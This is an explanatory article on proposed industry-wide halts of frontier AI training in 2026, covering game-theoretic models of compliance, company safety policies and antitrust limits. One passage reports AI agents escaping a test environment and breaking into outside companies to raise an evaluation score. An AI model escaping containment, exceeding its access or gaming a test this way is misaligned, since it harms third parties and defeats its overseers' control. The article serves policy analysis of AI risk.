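# Industry-wide AI halts: whether rival developers would comply together, and what antitrust law allows

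## What an industry-wide halt is and how it became a live question in 2026

An industry-wide halt is a government order that stops a defined kind of artificial intelligence (AI) development at every frontier developer in a country at once. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Proposals for a halt usually target large training runs, in which a company uses data and a vast number of specialized chips to produce a new model. In the United States, the idea became a practical political issue in 2026, after staff and chief executives of competing companies said that progress might have to slow and that competition discouraged any one company from slowing first.

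A government can also halt a single company, say after an accident, and leave its rivals alone. A voluntary pause is a stop that developers choose or agree on without a legal order. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Politicians and reporters often don't distinguish between these measures, but an argument against one may not apply to another.

### One training run under each measure

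Suppose a company plans to begin pretraining its next model in January. Pretraining is the first stage of a training run, in which the model learns from an enormous body of data before the company refines it. If the government halts only that company, it can't start its January run, but its competitors can start theirs. The company keeps selling access to its existing models. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that if developers stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people would still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today, and researchers would keep studying them. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* also distinguishes training new models from inference, which means running finished ones.

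If the order covers the whole industry, every comparable training run stops on the same day, and no domestic rival can use the time to pull ahead. Companies can keep selling their existing products. A voluntary pause may stop the January run just as completely, but the company can restart it whenever it likes.

Pacing would let the run go ahead with restrictions. One design that Rodriguez describes is a slowly rising cap on the computing power any company may use to train a single model. Another is a checkpoint. A company builds freely until its model reaches a dangerous level of capability, then has to prove that it can keep the model under control before making it more powerful. A company that failed would have to halt, so pacing rules can include halts for individual firms.

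ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count a longer wait before release as pacing, because a company that holds back a finished model can keep building better ones internally.

An order to halt training would be hard to draft for two reasons. Some safety research requires training models, so the order would need an exception for it, and companies could be tempted to label ordinary work as safety research. A halt on training runs above a fixed size would also become less effective over time, because engineers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips. Rodriguez cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose early 2025 model rivaled the best American ones while reportedly using a fraction of the computing power.

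### The developers and why they watch one another

The main US frontier developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind laboratory develops Gemini; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, now part of SpaceX. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch them.

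Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and that a six-week delay is therefore "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so a rival that paused during those weeks would have returned to a changed market.

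Rodriguez says a company stands to lose customers, investors and the best researchers each week it holds back. She adds that the setback from pausing may grow. Today a month's pause puts a developer about a month behind. If a rival had AI systems that could do all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies running around the clock, the same pause might put the developer several months behind. This use of AI to build more capable AI, with less and less human work, is called recursive self-improvement, and it came up in nearly everything the companies said in 2026.

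Investors have a stake in whether a halt happens. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing expected to value it above two trillion dollars. After several chief executives endorsed a slowdown one weekend in September, stocks slipped on Monday morning because slower data center construction would mean fewer orders for chips and building materials, Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reported.

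Researchers can move between the companies, which sometimes makes the companies more cautious. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those firms become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. His account is self-serving and hard to check, but it is consistent with how quickly the companies react to one another.

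### The calls of 2026

An industry-wide halt became a live question soon after a security failure at OpenAI. On 21 July, the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* also describes two earlier shocks. In April, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model could find and exploit long-hidden software flaws, and in June it warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors.

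A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the total soon passed 1,200. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They went to the government because each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

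OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Amodei signed it, but support was uneven. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reproduces a tally, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He also found xAI conspicuously missing. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan later counted more than 1,300 signers "across every US frontier AI company", so some xAI staff may have joined afterwards. Either way, an industry-wide order would have to bind xAI, the company least represented at the launch.

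On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the statement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for developers to slow the growth of capabilities now. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for studying them to reveal much about their dangers. He changed his mind because of the speed-up from recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack. In his view, a more capable swarm of agents could turn such an attack into a catastrophe within 6 to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps.

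1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Amodei's precedent is the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, without waiting for others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. As Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains, the limits could apply to computing power, to the nature of training runs or to the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust law.
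3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, China above all, so far as anyone can verify compliance. The New Indian Express describes four ascending levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) pointed out that the first step binds only the company making the promise, while the other two also bind its competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* attacks a passage in which Amodei openly calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, because it covers those unwilling to cooperate. Since legislation takes time, he wanted the companies to work together voluntarily in the meantime.

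Three of his rivals quickly endorsed the idea, but only Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a specific commitment. Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added, as Outlook India reported, that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would not count as pacing under ChinaTalk's definition. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also expressed support, within hours according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, or within 48 hours according to The New Indian Express.

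President Trump rejected the call. He told reporters in Ireland on 13 September, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and posted the next day that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, although Amodei had not proposed one.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, replied more sharply. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him as writing that if the unreleased models were frightening enough, the companies should go ahead and slow down, and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He is right that no law forbids a company to pause on its own, but the signers of the July statement had complained of pressure from rivals, which his remark does not address.

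Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. By then Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait for itself, exempting safety work, and had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

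In the second essay, Amodei proposes pacing AI development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The first reason is a strong argument against a pause by one company or country, but a weak one against a pause that binds everyone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favor a pause that included all the relevant parties. Amodei's legislation would also permit narrower stops. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it would let the government block models it judged unsafe, and would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing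 their models further. A developer that missed a threshold would have to stop while its rivals continued.

### Whether the government could order a halt today

No US statute now in force appears to give the government express power to order every frontier developer to stop training. Trump claims "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", but the powers nearest to hand do other things:

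- His executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models before release and, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes, gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch.
- Export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in the summer, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported. That restriction hit one company's finished products, which is close to the reverse of a halt on training.
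- The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president put government contracts first and allocate materials for national defense. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* calls its use on advanced AI largely untested, and presidents have used it to get more production, not less.

The administration may be building something stronger in practice. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a "de facto" licensing system for AI models whose terms the government had not yet published. Licensing the release of models would not amount to a general halt to training, and a president who ordered such a halt without new legislation could expect a court challenge.

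If Congress created the power to order a halt, would the companies obey an order that bound all of them more readily than one aimed at a single company? Without an order, could they legally agree among themselves to pause?

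## How binding every rival changes a firm's reasons to comply

An order that binds every developer removes much of a company's fear of losing ground to its rivals, but it also tempts the company to keep training in secret, since doing so while its rivals paused could build a lead that it might never win in open competition. Firms have more reason to obey a common order than a single-firm order only if the reduced fear outweighs this added temptation.

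### A model with two firms

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Two firms compete at the frontier, and each either stops training or continues. What a firm gets, in profit or in anything else its managers value, depends on both choices:

| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm stops** | R | S |
| **Firm continues** | T | P |

The letters are standard in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. R is the reward for stopping together, P is the punishment when both continue, T is the temptation to continue alone, and S is the "sucker's payoff" for stopping alone.

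Now suppose the government orders a stop. It catches a violator with probability q, and the violator then loses F, perhaps through a fine or a lost license. The expected penalty is q times F, so it is 2 if a violator has a one-in-four chance of losing 8.

If the rival has stopped, a firm gets R by obeying and, on average, T − qF by disobeying, so it obeys if qF is at least T − R. If the rival continues, the firm gets S by obeying and, on average, P − qF by disobeying, so it obeys if qF is at least P − S.

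An order aimed at one firm leaves its rival free to continue, so the firm has reason to comply only if the expected penalty reaches P − S. Under a common order that the rival obeys, the expected penalty has to reach T − R. A common order is therefore easier to enforce only if T − R is smaller than P − S.

If T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, and there is no penalty, each firm does better by continuing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival stops, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival continues. Both firms therefore continue and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios described the developers' position in July 2026. An order that binds only one firm needs an expected penalty of at least 2, while an order that binds both needs only 1 if each firm trusts the other to obey.

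Suppose the expected penalty is 1.5. If its rival has stopped, a firm gets 3 by complying and 2.5 by cheating, so it complies. If its rival continues, the firm gets 0 by complying and 0.5 by cheating, so it cheats. "All comply" and "all continue" are both stable, because neither firm gains by changing course alone. The penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if and only if it expects the others to. The same holds for any expected penalty between 1 and 2. Such a penalty is too weak to stop a firm whose rival continues, but it can keep both firms in compliance if each expects the other to comply.

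The result reverses if the gain from secret training is large enough. T might rise to 8, for example, because a few months of work while the rival stands still would give the cheater a commanding lead. An order to one firm still needs an expected penalty of 2, since T doesn't enter that calculation, but a common order now needs a penalty of 5. If the expected penalty under a common order is only 3, the stable outcome is that one firm obeys and the other cheats. The cheater gets 5 rather than the 3 it would get by obeying, and the obedient firm gets 0 rather than the −1 it would get by cheating too.

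### What a firm believes about its rival

A firm usually has to decide before it knows what its rival will do. If it thinks the rival will comply with probability b, it weights the two requirements by their chances and obeys if

qF ≥ b(T − R) + (1 − b)(P − S).

With T = 4, the right-hand side is 2 − b, so a firm facing an expected penalty of 1.5 obeys if it sees at least an even chance that its rival will. With T = 8, the right-hand side becomes 2 + 3b, so the more confident a firm is that its rival will obey, the larger the expected penalty needed to make it obey too. Assuring a firm that everyone else has stopped would therefore encourage it to obey when T = 4, but discourage it when T = 8 unless the penalty also rose.

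A common order also raises b. When an order binds only one firm, b is close to zero, because the rival has no duty to stop and has good commercial reasons to continue. A legal duty on both firms gives each some reason to expect the other to comply.

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, studied a similar kind of trust in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In their model, two firms each choose between stopping for good and developing further, which risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When the danger is high enough that a firm would stop at once if its rival did, the outcome depends on how much the firms trust each other. With low trust, they race until disaster in every equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which neither gains by changing its plan. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing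 until disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, an endless race between two rational firms becomes very unlikely.

In the model, each firm would also like to stop second, after confirming its rival has stopped. Somewhat faster detection can make this problem worse because it makes waiting easier. An order with one date for everyone would leave less room for this waiting, although a firm could still delay complying.

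Conditional promises are another way to raise trust. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a 2010 result by Kalai and colleagues that mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma becomes stable if each player can commit to cooperate on condition that the other makes the same commitment. The paper also notes that the players have to reveal their commitments to each other, which may be impractical. An order that took effect only once it covered every developer would work in much the same way, with the government supplying the commitment.

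### How fear of catastrophe changes the payoffs

The numbers so far don't specify how dangerous the firms think their work is. A firm that fears losing control of its own AI should put a lower value on racing ahead alone, which makes T smaller.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be before a firm would rather nobody build than build alone. Let W be the value of winning the race, D the size of the loss from a catastrophe, and p the chance that the winner's AI causes one. If nobody builds, the payoff R is zero. The payoff T from building alone is (1 − p)W − pD, which falls below zero once p exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, T is smaller than R, so a firm that was sure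 its rivals had stopped would need no penalty to obey, but it would still build if it expected them to build.

The result depends heavily on W. One commenter objected that an executive may believe fast progress would let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age, which would make winning very valuable. The post also treats the choice as whether to build superintelligence, but a manager deciding whether to break a halt would be considering a single training run, which may add little danger and a lot of revenue. For that decision, T could stay well above R even at a company whose leaders fear catastrophe.

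In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose any speed from a full pause to a full race. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the top speed. Once the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. There is no regulator, so only the fear of disaster restrains the firms.

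The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarizes how dangerous racing is:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint between level firms is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and a race at full speed in all circumstances is not.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them, so either equilibrium is possible. If the rival never slows down, a leader that slows until the rival catches up gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going, even though both firms would prefer mutual restraint.

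In the middle range, a common order could succeed with a modest penalty, because each firm mainly needs assurance that the others will stop. Below the lower cutoff, that assurance would not be enough, and the government would have to rely on penalties. Nobody knows which range real developers are in. The model also leaves out public harm that firms don't count as their own loss, so restraint could be best for society even where firms would only race.

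### More than two firms

Each of the five main US frontier developers has four rivals. Suppose a single cheater leaves a compliant firm as badly off as if it had stopped alone. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all four comply is about 66%. With T = 4, the expected penalty needed to make a firm comply then rises from 1.1 to about 1.34. The single-cheater assumption is harsh, since a cheater far behind the frontier might do the others little damage.

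*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of races among several teams. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that its AI works without disaster equals the safety level it chose. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

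If none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. With μ and enmity (e) both at 1, the chance of disaster is one half for two teams and four fifths for five. Halving enmity cuts the chance to zero for two teams and to three fifths for five.

This model doesn't include a halt, because some team always builds the AI. But its formulas show how tempting it is to cut corners when every other team is perfectly safe, which is close to the temptation to break a common order. With μ and e at 1, a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01, however many rivals it has. The extra danger matters only if that team wins, which happens about half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. The net gain is about 0.005 with two teams and 0.008 with five, so a team gains more by cheating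 when it has more obedient rivals.

More teams can make the race more dangerous, but they reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The winner is then likely to be a strong team that had no need to take chances.

More recent work by economists mostly agrees that firms race harder when they have more rivals. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and find that splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources toward speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value for them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies a similar "suicide region", in which competition drives firms to invest and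 deploy as fast as possible despite expecting a loss. Executives who say they want to slow down while their firms speed up may therefore be telling the truth.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares restraint by one firm with a rule that binds all of them. In the model, three developers go from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, they put half of their computing power into research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one developer slows to the pace that would be best for the three jointly, its rivals slow only part of the way and the risk falls to 57%. If a rule holds all three to that pace, the risk falls to 6%. One developer's restraint achieves 27% of what the common rule achieves.

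These figures give a government a reason to bind everyone, but they don't show that everyone would obey. If all developers comply equally, their order stays the same, so each can still gain by advancing in secret. In Gan's model, a developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with one in three when all are level. The pressure to keep advancing also rises with the number of developers. Without a common rule, each of two developers will accept another month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by at least 5.0 percentage points. That threshold rises to 8.3 points with three developers and 10.6 with four. A common rule for three developers lowers it to 0.25 points.

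The exact figures deserve little weight. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that developers would choose to spend half their computing power on research. With a 25% risk of catastrophe at full speed, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If each extra developer brings its own fixed amount of danger, developers may slow down as their number grows, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

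Gan also shows that the effect of a common rule depends on what it covers. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. If the audits led every developer to raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, racing developers in Gan's model would also raise the share they spend on research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to about 54%. A halt on large training runs could have the same weakness if companies moved the freed chips to research that the order didn't cover.

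### Leaders and laggards

A halt keeps developers in the ranking they held on the day it began. The leader still has the best model on the market, while a company close behind loses its chance to catch up. The same halt can therefore harm one firm much more than another.

Suppose the leader would gain 1 by cheating while its rival has stopped, and the laggard would gain 3, because a secret training run could carry it past the leader. Either firm would lose 3 by stopping alone. An expected penalty of 2 would deter the leader from cheating if it could trust the laggard to stop. But the laggard does better by continuing whether or not the leader stops, and the leader, expecting this, continues too. The government has to set the penalty high enough to deter the firm with the most to gain, or neither firm will comply.

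The firm most tempted to break a halt could be the leader rather than the one in last place. A company far behind would gain little from cheating, since it might not catch up before inspectors found its training run. The leader might gain the most if recursive self-improvement made a few extra months much more valuable. It can also expect its lead to shrink during the halt, since rivals keep installing chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes this point about two countries that pause together.

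*Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a different arrangement for unequal firms. In its restrained equilibrium, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up with the leader, and then both hold back together. Depending on the size of the gap and the level of danger, the leader may slow down or pause while the follower catches up. The leader gives up its advantage in return for a safer future, and the follower never has to agree to stay behind. A halt that stopped both firms on the same day would keep the follower behind for as long as it lasted. A government that wanted laggards to comply willingly might have to let them catch up first, which would mean more training by more companies before the halt.

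### Whether a common order makes cheating easier to detect

The comparison so far assumes the same chance of detection, q, under either order, but an order covering every developer could raise it. If no developer may run a large training job, a cloud company or chip supplier that notices one has a reason to report it without needing to know whose it is. Rivals that have stopped also have more to lose from an undetected cheater. But a firm that is secretly training has good reason not to draw inspectors to the industry.

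Inspectors also have more firms to watch when an order binds everyone. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of catching a single firm that violates the order, and a firm that is caught loses 4. The expected penalty is 2, just enough for a single-firm order when T = 4. If the same team has to cover five firms and its chance of catching each falls to 10%, the expected penalty drops to 0.4, below the 1 that a common order needs. Binding everyone halves the required expected penalty in this example, so it helps only if the chance of catching each firm stays above 25%.

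Whether a firm complies depends on how quickly rivals would detect cheating, as well as how likely they are to detect it. In another version of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, rivals can see a firm's models only after it deploys them. This gives a cheater a lead equal to the delay times 1 − g. With a six-month delay and safety research advancing at half of top speed (g = 0.5), the lead equals three months of full-speed work. At high levels of danger, firms hold back however long the delay is, but at moderate levels they do so only if it is short enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. A later section covers other ways of checking compliance and their drawbacks.

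Armstrong and his co-authors found that disaster can become more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. With two teams, and μ and e both set to 1, the chance of disaster rises from one half when nobody knows any team's capability to two thirds when everyone knows. A team that knows a rival is close takes more risks to stay ahead. The two findings are compatible because knowing that a rival has stopped can help a firm to stop, even though knowing how close the rival is can push it to race. Inspectors could report whether each company has stopped without revealing how good its unreleased models are, although a report detailed enough to convince rivals might reveal both.

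### Penalties and voluntary pledges

If detection is weak, a government can raise F instead. The Anh Han and co-authors have studied sanctions in AI races since 2019 using evolutionary game theory, which assumes that strategies spread when they earn more than others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the conditions under which safe development is best for the whole group from those under which it would spread. The paper also considers races among many teams and the lasting harm to a team that is found out.

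*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) finds that punishing unsafe developers by slowing them down generally reduces unsafe behavior, even when the punishment is not very efficient. Very efficient punishment can also suppress fast development when the danger is low and society would benefit from the speed. A severe penalty for breaking a halt would do the same harm if the halt turned out to be unnecessary.

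In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose letting each developer choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely, with sanctions only for signers who break it. In their model of a short race, this leads to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario they consider. The approach is less promising for a halt, because a developer that refused to sign could keep training, and one such developer might be enough to make the others regret signing. Evolutionary models like theirs also suit large populations whose members copy successful behavior over time better than a few companies that must respond to an order by a fixed date.

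### An experiment with human players

Most of this work is theory, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran an experiment with a simple race game, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The analysis covers 338 participants who played in pairs for at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

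The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players safer. They found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. This is discouraging for a government that hopes to secure compliance by raising qF, since the penalty formula implies that people are more careful when their expected loss is higher.

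The players did respond to each other. In the fullest statistical models, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. This fits an assurance game, in which each side does what it expects the other to do. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. The researchers looked for both patterns after their original predictions failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

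*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduced the race with language models as the players and extended it to more than two companies. The models' strategies were more extreme than people's, but this is weak evidence of how a company's board would behave. Neither experiment included an order to stop. In both, the setback risk fell on each player separately, whereas a catastrophe would hit every developer. The experiments therefore can't show how much a real developer would expect to gain by cheating on rivals that had stopped, or whether that gain would exceed what it would lose by stopping alone.

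## What AI companies have said and done about slowing if rivals do

The developers' policies and conduct are some evidence of how much they fear stopping alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have both put in writing how a rival's behavior could change what they do. In 2026, both also slowed some of their work without waiting for anyone else.

### OpenAI's and Google's written policies

OpenAI made the oldest of these promises in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. It committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

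The commitment in OpenAI's Charter applies when a rival is about to win the race. OpenAI would end the race by becoming that rival's partner, and the rival would keep building, so this isn't a promise to pause if rivals pause. The Charter also names no outside judge of whether a rival is safety-conscious enough, so a competitor could hardly count on OpenAI's help in its own plans.

OpenAI still had the Charter on its website on 24 June 2026, including the clause about stepping aside for another project. But it had published new principles two months earlier, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, found no mention of stepping aside in them. In the new principles, OpenAI wrote that it expected to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is closer to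 a joint pause than anything in the Charter, but it is weaker than a commitment to stop.

OpenAI has a separate policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. When it released version 2 in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

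Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. The four conditions make it less of a loophole than its first sentence suggests. Under the clause, OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a careless rival, but it has no duty to slow down when a rival does. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of how it managed the most serious risks.

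Google organizes its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) around the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without extra protection. The framework reached version 3.1 on 17 April, and Google DeepMind still listed that version as the newest in late July. Rivals can learn from these thresholds when Google would add protections, but not whether it would stop training if everyone else did.

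### Anthropic's conditional commitments

Anthropic originally promised to stop regardless of what its rivals were doing. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. If its safeguards fell behind, Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as PC Gamer quotes the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the promise covered both development and deployment. It was revocable, because Anthropic could always amend the policy.

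Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. One executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, gives a fuller explanation. It argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is strongest for a company level with several rivals. A company with a long lead could stop for a while and still be ahead when it resumed, and Anthropic makes a separate promise for that case.

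Version 3.4 contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection. It will delay its own work until it does.
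- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. In July, Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing rate of progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Both promises to delay therefore concern a late stage of AI development.

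Neither promise would apply in a close race with one careless competitor, even if every other developer had strong safeguards. Anthropic wouldn't have a significant lead, and it couldn't claim that all its competitors had such safeguards.

Anthropic's policy has no clause for rivals that stop training. If they all stopped, Anthropic might have clear evidence that nobody else would soon build a highly capable model, and the promise it made for when it is in the lead could apply. It would then have to delay until it could make its safety argument. If it already had a strong argument, it could keep training after its rivals had stopped.

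Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and have to use its judgment. Since April, it has also said in the policy that it may pause in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Rivals can't base their plans on a decision that Anthropic leaves to its own discretion, but the wording lets the company do more than it has promised.

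### What executives and staff said in 2026

The staff who signed the July statement cited "intense competitive pressure" as their reason for not slowing alone, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Anthropic had given the same reason in February. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, with support from a third party when the time came, rather than a pause itself. Some were more urgent. Axios reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that, to survive, people must coordinate to slow the race.

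Anthropic had made a similar request as a company on 4 June, when it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. Amodei said in November that a pause would be "infeasible and undesirable". That doesn't quite contradict the request, since a company can want a way to pause without wanting to use it, but it leaves unclear when, if ever, he would want a pause.

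The blogger Scott Alexander had asked Amodei whether he would favor a pause that included everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, repeated the request in reply to the second essay. He suspects that Amodei would oppose a full pause even if everyone took part.

Amodei's answer would indicate what would make Anthropic obey a common order. If he objects to stopping only because others would keep going, his preferences are those of a player in an assurance game, and reliable assurance that the others would stop might be enough. If he would rather continue even after everyone else had stopped, the government would also need a penalty. Amodei has promised to stop if safe development proves impossible. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would discover this, or why anyone should expect it to stop if it did.

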